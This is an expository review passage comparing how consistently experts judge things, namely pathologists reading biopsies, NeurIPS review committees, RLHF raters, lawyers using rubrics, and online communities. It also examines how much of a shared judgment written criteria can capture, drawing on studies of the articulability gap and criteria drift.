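Judgments in other fields are easier to compare when they fall into a few classes. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, had 115 US pathologists each examine 60 breast biopsies, one slide per biopsy, from a pool of 240. Three leading specialists had already diagnosed all 240 independently and then met to settle their differences. The pathologists matched the panel's final diagnosis 75.3% of the time:

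| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer) | 48% |
| Benign without atypia | 87% |

The test included a much higher proportion of difficult cases than a pathologist normally sees. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports an estimate that, in normal practice, the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses based on a single slide but would consider more than half of atypia diagnoses too severe.

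Peer review also tests how far experts agree, with higher stakes for the people judged. NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers submitted. In 2014 its programme chairs sent a random tenth of the papers to two independent committees. They revisit the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated it with 882 papers. The committees did not know that another committee was reviewing the same paper.

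| | Cases with the same verdict | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologists and panel | 75% | 28% | 0.66 |
| Two committees, 2014 (166 papers) | 74% | 61% | 0.33 |
| Two committees, 2021 (882 papers) | 77% | 65% | 0.34 |

The raw agreement figures are almost the same, but kappa is much lower for the committees because both reject most papers and so would often agree by chance. The committees agreed little on which papers to accept. In 2021, each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

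Agreement was lower still about the very best papers. The 2021 committees picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists, hardly more than expected by chance. The choice also depended on how broadly interesting a paper was, so it may be more subjective than a score. Still, the result suggests that experts who agree on which outputs are acceptable may disagree on which is best, which is a problem for developers who use expert verdicts to pick the best output from many.

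### The same expert on another day

Experts disagree partly because each of them is inconsistent. To measure this inconsistency, researchers give an expert the same case again after she has had time to forget it. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, pathologists from eight US states read the same 60 breast specimens twice, at least nine months apart. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who reread breast biopsies months later repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of ductal carcinomas in situ, but only 53% of atypia cases.

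That 53% is only slightly higher than the 48% of pathologists who agreed with the panel on atypia. Much of the disagreement about atypia therefore seems to come from each pathologist's own inconsistency, which stable differences in outlook cannot explain.

How consistently experts repeat their own judgments depends heavily on the task and the delay. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists judged whether the level of a protein that guides treatment was above a cutoff. After training, their second-day verdicts matched their first-day verdicts 95.9% of the time at one cutoff and 91.4% at another. In *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, readers' agreement with their earlier readings of breast ultrasound images fell from a kappa of 0.77 after one month to 0.56 after three. This may be because readers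 remember some of their earlier answers after a short delay, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

#### Answers made up on the spot

An inconsistent rater may have had no opinion to begin with. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered political questions almost at random when asked again months later. They think people who rate AI outputs often do the same, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

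In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Researchers examining the dataset found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical reply to an identical message at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as answers with no preference behind them, 14 as opinions formed on the spot, four as signs of confusion about the task, and one as a real but unsettled view.

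This breakdown does not show how common made-up answers are, because the researchers selected cases where the scores differed. Of all 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, 20% had scores at least 15 points apart. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which messages could give someone a reason for a preference. They assume that a greeting cannot, so their finding that inconsistent ratings of generic content were always non-opinions partly follows from that assumption.

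Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that the raters weren't paying attention. They say that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the wording and type of content. In a second dataset, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version at 0.

In that dataset, the more consistent raters judged requests to be more harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. The researchers infer that inconsistency biases ratings towards leniency. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale itself could partly explain the link.

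The study doesn't describe these raters as experts, and specialists probably have firmer views within their specialty. But experts may also construct opinions on the spot when a labelling task includes a question that is new to them. For example, few psychiatrists have much experience deciding whether a chatbot should mention to someone in despair that it is an AI.

#### Changes in the rater's state

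A change that affects many raters in the same way is a systematic error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained strain, for example from reading many accounts of abuse, could cause such an error by leading annotators to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and postpone practical advice.

Suppose raters are under strain in 20% of comparisons, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. If raters would otherwise be evenly split, 53% of all comparisons favour the comforting reply. Adding more raters would not change this share. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the comforting reply gains 0.12 in reward. This effect is small for one pair, but it recurs across a whole class of messages, and training can amplify it.

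Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from raters yet, and their numbers are only illustrative. Their proposed audit would look for preferences that drift during a session or after a run of distressing messages, and for raters who share working conditions and drift together. Such drift would count as evidence only if it remained after accounting for changes in the topics, the model and the instructions. Testing the central prediction, that a preference for comfort grows with exposure, requires records that AI companies keep private. A pilot on public models could show whether they respond to distress in the predicted style, but not whether strained raters caused it.

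### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Carelessness, ambiguous cases, different values and different skill can all produce the same low ICC, but they leave different traces.

| Cause | If the experts judge the case again | Where they disagree | After they exchange reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The verdict often changes | Anywhere, including on easy cases | The careless expert corrects her slip |
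| Ambiguous case | The verdict often changes | On the same few cases, whoever judges them | They agree that it could go either way |
| Different values | Each repeats her verdict | In the same direction on the same kind of case | Each understands the other and keeps her verdict |
| Different skill | The better expert repeats her verdict, and the weaker one may repeat a mistake | Mostly on difficult cases | The weaker expert often sees what she missed |

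The most useful addition to the psychiatrists' study would be *repeat items*, which the same person scores more than once. Suppose each psychiatrist scored 60 of the replies again after several months. If their new scores for active listening matched their own earlier scores barely better than they matched a colleague's, most of the disagreement would come from each psychiatrist's own inconsistency. If the new scores matched their earlier ones almost perfectly, the psychiatrists would have stable opinions that differ. Rater C would probably give the same low scores for boundaries again, but that would not show whether the reason was a principle or C's interpretation of the rubric. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, repeat items cannot detect people who interpret a criterion differently but apply it consistently.

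*Rater-by-item analysis* splits each score into the quality of the case, the rater's general leniency and a remainder specific to that rater and case. Cortes and Lawrence did this with about 6,000 scores that reviewers gave to papers in 2014. Paper quality accounted for 46% of the variance, leniency for 9% and the remainder for 46%. They call the remainder subjective opinion, but each reviewer scored a paper only once, so the remainder must also contain random error. Correcting for leniency is easy but may not help much. In *How Reliable Is Ki-67 Immunohistochemistry in Grade 2 Breast Carcinomas?*, 15 pathologists estimated a marker of tumour growth, and adjusting for each one's usual tendency did not reduce the high variability.

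Among the psychiatrists, this analysis would attribute much of the disagreement on boundaries to differences in leniency, but very little of the disagreement on active listening. Switching from scores to preference comparisons would remove the effect of leniency, but it would not recover much information from Rater C, because Rater C would give two randomly chosen replies the same score of 2 for boundaries about 85% of the time.

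*Discussion followed by re-rating* shows whether an expert changes her mind when she hears another's reasons. In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, then showed committee chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had disagreed. In 48% of responses the chairs said the paper was borderline, in 45% they stood by their decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a close precedent that the other had missed. The responses cover only 99 of the 203 disputed papers, and Beygelzimer and colleagues note that people may be reluctant to change an opinion they have formed.

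The psychiatrists could share their reasons for how they scored a sample of disputed replies, then score them again in private to avoid group pressure. If Rater A adopted the strict rule after rereading the rubric, the dispute over boundaries was about wording. If both raters understood each other and neither changed their scores, a difference in values would be the more likely explanation.

*Interviews* can suggest how an expert judges, but the psychiatrists explained their scores only after giving them, and such explanations can be wrong, as they were for Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. Researchers could test Rater C's rule on pairs of new replies that differ only in whether they include the sentence "I am an AI, not a professional". If the rule is accurate, adding that sentence should raise Rater C's score for boundaries much more than Rater A's.

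None of these methods fully separates values from skill. Pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week agreed with the panel 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who read 20 or more. If the panel is right, this suggests a difference in skill. No such comparison is possible with three psychiatrists, who had 4, 13 and 8 years of experience.

### Settling disagreements or keeping them

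Most training methods need a single label or score for each case. One way to get it is adjudication, in which experts discuss a disputed case until they settle on an answer. Some developers of AI for eye screening have used this method. Adjudication can be better than a majority vote. In one case from the breast biopsy panel, two of the three specialists missed a tiny area of invasive cancer on their first reading, so a vote would have left it undiagnosed. The panel confirmed the cancer when it met.

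Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped the psychiatrists in their study. They argue that it assumes there is a correct answer that discussion can find, and that long discussions may produce conformity instead. One psychiatrist said that there is "no blood test for a good response". If there is no correct answer, adjudicating would mean asking someone to give up a defensible view of care.

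Supporters of *perspectivism* instead keep every verdict, because they treat disagreement as information. In *jury learning*, a model learns to predict how different annotators would judge a case, and the developer chooses whose predicted verdicts count. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research in which models that preserved individual annotators' perspectives did better than majority voting on subjective tasks. Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their outlook before they start scoring, so that developers can label each score with it. They also suggest making the system more cautious or calling in a person when experts strongly disagree.

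Cortes and Lawrence add a reason not to make every judge apply the same standard. If reviewers will make mistakes anyway, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, because then no type of paper is rejected every time.

But keeping every verdict means keeping the mistaken ones too. A model that predicts Rater C separately will learn to give nearly every reply a 2 for boundaries, whether those scores reflect a principle or a misreading. Ghafouri and colleagues object that methods for representing diverse preferences assume each answer expresses a preference. A chatbot also has to send one reply, so someone must decide how much weight each outlook gets. For a crisis line, a developer could give more weight to experts whose approach suits it, but the developer of a general chatbot doesn't know whether the next user will be curious or in danger.

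The choice should therefore depend on why the experts disagree. Adjudication suits questions with a factual answer that someone may have overlooked, such as whether a slide contains invasive cancer. Whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI is a policy question, and it is better for a developer to decide it openly and write the decision into the rubric than to rely on an average of 3.16. The original independent verdicts are worth storing in both cases, because researchers cannot reconstruct the disagreement from an agreed label.

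### Agreement without correctness

Even perfect agreement among the three psychiatrists would not have shown that they were right. They might all have approved of replies that reassure people but delay their treatment for years, a risk that Rater A raised in the interview. Agreement among a panel of specialists would not show that the panel was right either. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that their panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the diagnoses of the pathologists it judged.

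An expert panel's agreement on a disputed case means more when its members can check their answer against later events. The 13 specialists in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* reviewed ten difficult breast biopsies and discussed them in two meetings. In all ten cases, tissue removed later was benign and the next annual mammogram was normal.

Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 reviewers' scores with citations seven years later. Scores and citations were unrelated among accepted papers, with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation was 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace, so reviewers seem to have been somewhat better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. Citations are a poor measure of quality, and accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which weakens any correlation. But one rejected paper has since gathered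 more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

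## Measuring how much of a shared judgment can be written down

Even when people agree on which of two stories is better, a rubric may miss part of what their shared judgment is based on. Spangher and colleagues measured this articulability gap in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* by comparing models trained directly on people's verdicts with models that score texts against written criteria.

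### Three predictors of the same verdicts

The study uses judgments that people made for their own purposes, not labels collected for research. Its dataset, CreativePreferences, has 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from seven fields: mathematics, coding, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. Most of the judgments are votes and similar counts, and only about 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews or votes. They form 42 prediction tasks of three types:

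- *Gatekeepers' verdicts* accept or reject each text, as when a conference accepts a paper.
- *Experts' picks* select a few winners from a pool, as when an editor chooses the year's best very short stories.
- *Crowd votes* add up many people's reactions, such as upvotes or citations.

For each task, the researchers tried to build three predictors, each with more to go on than the one before.

1. The first uses only programs, which check such things as whether a code change makes failing tests pass.
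2. The second adds written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud" for a story. An LLM judge scores each text on every criterion, and another model learns from the verdicts how to combine the scores.
3. The full model is a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the texts and verdicts themselves. The researchers also trained a version that sees the criterion scores, and used whichever did better.

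The second predictor is more than a rubric, because it learns from verdicts how much each criterion matters. A rubric with hand-chosen weights would probably do worse.

The researchers measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen non-preferred one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The articulability gap is the full model's AUC minus the AUC of the predictor that uses written criteria. Dividing this gap by how far the full model's AUC exceeds 0.5 makes tasks easier to compare.

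One task is to predict which stories get many upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt.

| Predictor | AUC | Share of the full model's advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0.609 | 37% |
| Programs and written criteria | 0.665 | 57% |
| Full model | 0.792 | 100% |

The gap is 0.792 − 0.665 = 0.127. The full model beats guessing by 0.292, so the criteria miss 0.127 / 0.292, or 43%, of the preference that the full model can predict. Readers may also share preferences that the full model did not learn, which the gap does not include.

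### Finding the criteria automatically

A gap means little if the researchers overlooked good criteria. They therefore started with 53,413 criteria from online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and used four automatic methods to find more. In one method, an LLM receives some texts with their verdicts and proposes criteria that would predict those verdicts. It then receives the texts whose verdicts the criteria predicted wrongly and proposes more criteria.

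Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that represents each text by a small number of active features out of a larger set. Each feature tends to correspond to one recognisable concept. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes how such features become criteria:

1. The autoencoder converts each text into a list of feature strengths.
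2. A statistical model selects the features that best predict the verdicts.
3. For each selected feature, an LLM compares texts where it is strong with texts where it is absent, and describes the difference in words.

Spangher and colleagues then had an LLM improve the wording of each criterion. The LLM did not see the verdicts, so it could make a criterion clearer but could not tailor it to the right answers.

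#### Estimating what the search missed

To estimate the value of criteria they had not found, the researchers borrowed capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. If most of the animals in a new catch already carry tags from an earlier one, few remain uncaught. Here the catch is a round of proposed criteria. If G is the AUC gained by searching and μ is the share of proposals in the last round that were new, the criteria still missing should add at most

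G × μ / (1 − μ)

For story upvotes, searching for more criteria had added 0.015 to the AUC, and 37% of the last round's proposals were new. The limit on what undiscovered criteria could add is therefore 0.015 × 0.37 / 0.63 = 0.009, which would raise the criteria's AUC to 0.674, far below 0.792. In four other tasks, including predicting which BBC articles are most read and which papers a conference picks for special presentations, the limit is high enough that undiscovered criteria could close the whole gap.

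The formula assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. To test it, the researchers took 30 points across seven searches and compared the limit predicted at each point with what the search found afterward. They write in the main text that the limit held at all 30 points, but the table in their appendix shows it holding at only 18, with two borderline cases. It held at 13 of the 16 points from the third round on. After two rounds of the search on stories, the predicted limit was 0.002, but later rounds added 0.011. Even an error several times that size would leave most of the gap on stories open.

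### Removing misleading cues

The full model could also do better because it uses cues that predict verdicts without reflecting quality. For example, a press release with newswire formatting may be more likely to get coverage, and a code change marked as unfinished is less likely to be accepted. To find such cues, the researchers checked whether each feature still predicted verdicts among otherwise similar texts, and asked an LLM whether the feature measured quality or circumstances. They deleted some cues from the texts, and for others they compared only texts that had the same cue. For the rest, they estimated how much of a model's score could be predicted from the cues and subtracted that part.

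Subtracting 70 cues from the story model's score lowered its AUC from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the criteria's 0.665. But of 13 tasks tested this way, the full model stayed above the criteria in only three, and in one of those the margin was 0.005. The researchers consider the other ten results uninformative because subtracting a cue also removes real quality that goes along with it. For example, a longer story may also be a better one. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means this test cannot rule out misleading cues in most tasks.

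Posting time is a particular problem for the stories. A story's posting time and place in the thread predicted its upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model did from the text. The full model does not see this information, but it could pick some of it up indirectly, since early posters may write differently. In the version of the analysis that tested this, allowing for timing reduced the gap from 0.097 to 0.037. Comparing only stories with similar places in the thread reduced the gap by about 30%. So part of the 43% probably reflects who posts early rather than what readers like.

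### Which judgments resisted words

This table shows how much the written criteria captured of the full model's advantage over guessing. The figures are calculated from the study's AUCs for one task of each type per field.

| Field | Gatekeepers' verdicts | Experts' picks | Crowd votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | Paper accepted: 61% | Special presentation: 64%* | Citations: 58% |
| Fiction and long posts | Post removed by moderators: 27% | Year's best very short stories: no gap | Story upvotes: 57% |
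| Journalism | Press release covered: 91%* | Place on homepage: 95% | Most-read articles: 86%* |
| Mathematics | Answer accepted by the asker: 92% | Answer given a bounty: 90% | Answer votes: 74% |
| Coding | Answer accepted by the asker: 88% | Answer given a bounty: 92% | Answer votes: 92% |
| Humour | Post removed by moderators: 68% | TV show's favourite jokes: 88%* | Joke upvotes: 85% |
| Law and policy | Agency responded to a comment: 88% | Agency changed a rule: 85% | – |

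\* Undiscovered criteria could close the gap.

In all six fields that had both expert picks and crowd votes, the criteria captured more of the expert picks, though in coding the difference was negligible. Expert picks should have had the largest gaps if expertise were what makes a judgment hard to put into words. Spangher and colleagues suggest that the number of judges matters instead. Gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment (a rank correlation of 0.46), which they connect with Collins's idea that some tacit knowledge belongs to a community. But they also find that the number of judges mostly follows from the type of judgment and explains only about 15% of the variation between tasks.

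There are other reasons not to rule out expertise as a cause of the gap. Experts' picks were hard for any model to predict. On editors' picks of the best very short stories, the criteria reached an AUC of only 0.605 and the full model did no better, so the lack of a gap may mean that neither captured much of the editors' taste. The types also do not separate experts from laypeople. Scientists supply the citations that count as crowd votes, while anyone with a question can award a bounty. When the researchers grouped 19 tasks by the judges' training, the average gap was 26% for judges with no formal training, 11–16% for those with four to seven years, and 39% for the most highly trained, who were conference reviewers and citing scientists. They made this comparison after seeing the gaps, so the pattern still needs testing.

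The 27% for moderators shows how a gap can arise without any tacit knowledge. The criteria reached an AUC of 0.606 when fitted to all four Reddit communities together, and between 0.696 and 0.837 when fitted to each one separately. The communities apparently weighted the criteria differently, so no single set of weights suited them all. However, separate models for subfields did not close the gap in eight other tasks, including story upvotes by genre.

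### What a rubric would choose

A gap in AUC matters most to a developer if it changes which output is chosen. The researchers tested this on groups of texts written by people, such as stories written for the same prompt. Each predictor chose one text per group. *Selection regret* is how much more often the full model chose a text that people had preferred than the criteria-based predictor did. Across 523 story prompts, the full model chose a preferred story 72.8% of the time and the criteria-based predictor 66.7%, a regret of 6.1 percentage points. Choosing at random would have succeeded 54.2% of the time.

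Regret was positive in 13 of 16 tasks, but this count overstates the evidence. The three academic tasks had no such groups, so regret there only restates the gap in AUC. The full model was clearly better on three of the other 13 tasks (story upvotes and two tasks with mathematics answers). It was clearly worse at choosing captions for cartoons that neither predictor could see.

A second experiment used texts written by language models, because developers use rubrics to train models that write. For each prompt, the researchers mixed outputs from three model families with human-written texts and had both predictors rank them. The text the full model ranked first was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the text the criteria ranked first was at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting by stated criteria loses some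 of the unstated preference, while selecting with the full model keeps more of the stated preference. On stories, the criteria favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

No people judged these outputs, so both rankings could be wrong. The researchers also did not train a model on either score. In an earlier version with 16 outputs from a single model, they detected no difference between the two rankings, which they attribute to the outputs being too similar in quality. The loss may therefore be small when a developer chooses among drafts of similar quality.

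### What the gap consists of

Misleading cues and unfinished searches may explain the gap in some tasks. The researchers also tested whether their models caused it. Rewriting the criteria to suit each LLM judge raised the AUC by at most 0.05. Even with the best combination of judge and wording, the criteria's AUC was 0.08 below the full model's on paper acceptance and 0.14 below it on stories. More complex ways of combining the scores hardly helped. The gap was no larger for texts that Llama could have seen before this training, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

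Some of the full model's advantage over the criteria did not carry over to newer data. When the researchers trained it on jokes up to 2018 and tested it on jokes from the next two years, its lead fell from 0.060 to 0.007. It did worse than the criteria on newer press releases. Its lead on paper acceptance barely changed, from 0.156 to 0.144.

#### Describable texts, unstated rules

To test whether the stories contain something that words cannot convey, the researchers had an LLM describe each story in 60 words without seeing its votes or the criteria, then trained a model on the descriptions instead of the stories. This model reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the same number of full stories and 0.665 for the criteria. The descriptions therefore preserved 77% of the full-story model's advantage over the criteria. In a smaller test, plot summaries without evaluative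 language did about as well as the original descriptions.

So most of what the full model used can be described for any particular story. But nobody has written down a general rule for telling which descriptions readers will like, and the model still had to learn that from votes. Similarly, an editor might be able to summarise a manuscript accurately but not say why it will sell.

Two people also read texts on which the full model did much better than the criteria. They could often name what the criteria had missed, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea. But when the researchers turned descriptions of such texts into new criteria, the gap narrowed in only six of 15 tasks, by at most 0.025. A criterion that names a quality is not enough if the judge cannot recognise that quality. For instance, an LLM that reads one text at a time has little basis for deciding whether an idea is new.

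With citations, for example, giving the criteria predictor information about how similar papers had fared closed 46% of the gap without adding any criteria. Asking the LLM judge for an overall verdict worked even better. The verdict alone reached an AUC of 0.835, and combined with the criteria it reached 0.868, close to the full model's 0.884. This shows that scoring a paper criterion by criterion can discard information the judge already has. That information may include which papers became famous, so the result does not prove that the judge has good taste.

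Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that they have only ruled out other explanations and have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge of the kind people have. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and a good one might capture what the automatic search missed. They trained each full model only once, and counts such as citations measure attention as well as quality. The evidence that criteria miss something real is strongest for stories and citations, but even there the size of the gap depends on the judge, the search and the model trained on the verdicts.

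### Criteria extracted from chatbot comparisons

Other researchers have extracted criteria from the preference comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025) compressed such data into written principles. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) removed questions with objectively correct answers from seven datasets and analysed the rest with sparse autoencoders. Each autoencoder represents the difference between two replies with 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. An LLM describes each feature, and a regression estimates how it affects people's choices between replies of equal length.

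The features reached an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, so they achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. An earlier abstract, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal in six datasets. These results are consistent with Spangher and colleagues' view that concepts people can state capture much, but not all, of a shared preference.

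The two-thirds figure comes from predictions that Movva and colleagues made using the strengths of the features themselves, not an LLM's scores on descriptions of them, so it doesn't measure how much can be put into words. They acknowledge that a short description rarely captures a feature fully. When Spangher and colleagues had an LLM describe 12 features of their story model and scored stories on the descriptions, the scores hardly correlated with 11 of the features. However, 32 features is a small number, and a longer list of criteria might do better.

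Incomplete criteria can still reveal verdicts that a developer does not want to train on. On LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and that users often preferred toxic content to a refusal. A reward model trained on those verdicts would have learned this preference without any explicit sign of it. Relabelling the harmful examples improved a model's safety score by 37% without reducing its general performance.

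### When to leave the judgment to people

Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap before choosing a training method. They think instructions and rubrics probably suffice when the gap is small, but they urge caution when it is large. If models cannot learn the tacit part, they suggest leaving the judgment to people.

A large gap is a reason to train on verdicts instead of relying on a rubric alone, because the gap consists of verdicts that a trained model predicted and the criteria did not. It does not itself make the case for people, which has to rest on what the trained model also misses. Paper acceptance offers a hint that people can catch some of what a model misses. The average recommendation of half a paper's reviewers predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model. But those recommendations help determine the decision, so reviewers had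 an advantage that no outside predictor could have.

The full model's other weaknesses are better reasons to keep people involved. It used misleading cues, and what it had learned about jokes and press releases went out of date, so it would need new verdicts from people even if it predicted old ones perfectly. How it reaches a verdict is also harder to inspect than a list of criteria. A developer could use the full model to rank outputs, check its choices against the criteria, and send the cases where the two differ to an expert. On story prompts where only one of the two picked a preferred story, the full model did so 101 times and the criteria 69 times, so it wouldn't be safe to ignore either.

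## Trials of written rubrics against overall verdicts

Spangher and colleagues' criteria came from an automatic search, so their articulability gap might shrink if people wrote the criteria. But people find it hard to write criteria before they have seen what they are judging. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this problem criteria drift. People need to grade outputs to find out what criteria they need for grading.

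### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar and colleagues watched nine people who build products with language models, mostly engineers and consultants, as they set up automatic checks on a model's output. For each of 100 tweets, the model had to pick out up to three well-known names and describe each one in a sentence. Participants chose criteria and marked outputs as good or bad, and GPT-4 wrote candidate checks for each criterion. The software then kept the checks that best matched the participants' marks.

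Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, although the software made them finish and start again to do so. The same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most names. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks. A model trained on those marks would learn a standard that the person no longer held.

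The same written criterion could also mean different things to different participants. Two of them had a rule against hashtags. One did not want the model to extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while the other only wanted it to drop the # sign. Both got a check that looked for the # character, which was right for only one of them.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to this particular model's outputs. They are guessing, since sessions with the tool lasted at most 40 minutes. The participants were also experts in building software, so the study doesn't show how much a radiologist's criteria would drift.

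Drift may mean that people are learning what matters, or that they are overfitting their criteria to the few outputs they have seen. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues raised this question in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2026), after a study with five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay people who had used such services, and five LLMs. Each wrote criteria for three requests, such as one for dietary advice on Crohn's disease. They wrote their first criteria after reading only the request, then revised or added to them after seeing three answers.

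The dietitians began with precise professional standards, such as requiring a recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar. They wrote nothing about whether an answer was easy to understand until they had seen some answers, and then added an average of 4.2 criteria about it. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it. This looks like learning, because she presumably already disapproved of the diet but had no reason to mention it before. But all three groups, including the LLMs, also began to write criteria describing features of the specific answers they saw, such as bulleted lists, and this looks more like overfitting.

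Szymanski and colleagues did not test which criteria led to better scores. A study could do so by applying the early and late criteria to answers from a different model and comparing the scores with experts' overall verdicts. Criteria should still work on the new answers if they reflect what experts had learned, rather than overfitting. For now, Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any output, then review outputs for errors and omissions if there is money for it.

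### Lawyers with and without a rubric

The three psychiatrists disagreed even with a shared rubric, but that study had no overall verdicts to compare with the rubric scores. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of judgment from 51 practising lawyers. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. Their experience ranged from 3 to 35 years, with a median of 10.

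The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a legal AI company, and represent work at large commercial firms, such as drafting questions for a first client interview or a checklist for closing a share purchase. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria.

Yang and colleagues had no outcome to check the lawyers' judgments against. Even the result of a case is weak evidence of a brief's quality, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts. They therefore created the differences in quality themselves, by instructing Claude Opus 4.6 to write each document at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level of depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The right answer for any pair was the document written at the higher level. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience considered the differences realistic.

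For each task, a lawyer received three documents, one from each level. Lawyers alternated between scoring all three with the rubric on one task and choosing the better document in each pair on the next. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

| | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order after pooling the lawyers | 0.15 | 0.91 |
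| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Choices do much better in the second row because pooling reduces random error. Each pair of levels in each task had 17 choices on average. If each choice is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling helped the rubrics much less. Their average scores put the excellent documents above the intermediate ones in only 57% of tasks, compared with 97% for the pooled choices. Having more lawyers apply a rubric will not help if it leaves out what makes one document better than another.

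The scores on individual criteria suggest that this is what happened. In about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion, the better and worse documents received the same score. When the scores differed, the better document scored higher only slightly more than half the time.

#### The effect of length

The higher-quality document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who just preferred long documents would have seemed to judge quality very well. To test for this preference, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of the pairs again. They kept the excellent document in each pair but replaced the weaker one with a new version, which was longer than the excellent document by about as much as the old version had been shorter. The share of choices favoring the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

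If extra length helps excellent and weaker documents equally, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent document 57% of the time when both documents were the same length. About two-thirds of its original advantage over chance was therefore associated with length. This isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer document may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting the weaker documents to a target length may have improved them.

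The 57% is close to the 54.2% that the lawyers achieved with rubrics, so the advantage of overall verdicts may be much smaller than the first results suggest. The two figures are not directly comparable, however, because the follow-up covered only pairs that included an excellent document, and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

Lawyers with four to seven years of practice chose the intended document 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. If tacit knowledge grows with experience, the senior lawyers should have done better. They may be worse at this task, or they may be less impressed by length, in which case their lower score reflects good judgment. There were only seven of them, so the difference could also be chance.

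Yang and colleagues caution that their instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real document may be thorough but unclear. The instructions may also have left traces of style that a reader can notice without following the legal argument. They add that other rubrics might have done better and that all the tasks came from US commercial practice.

The experiment also changed two things at once, because the lawyers without a rubric compared documents instead of scoring them one by one. People generally find comparison easier, whether or not they have tacit knowledge. A third condition, in which lawyers gave each document a single overall score, would help separate the two effects.

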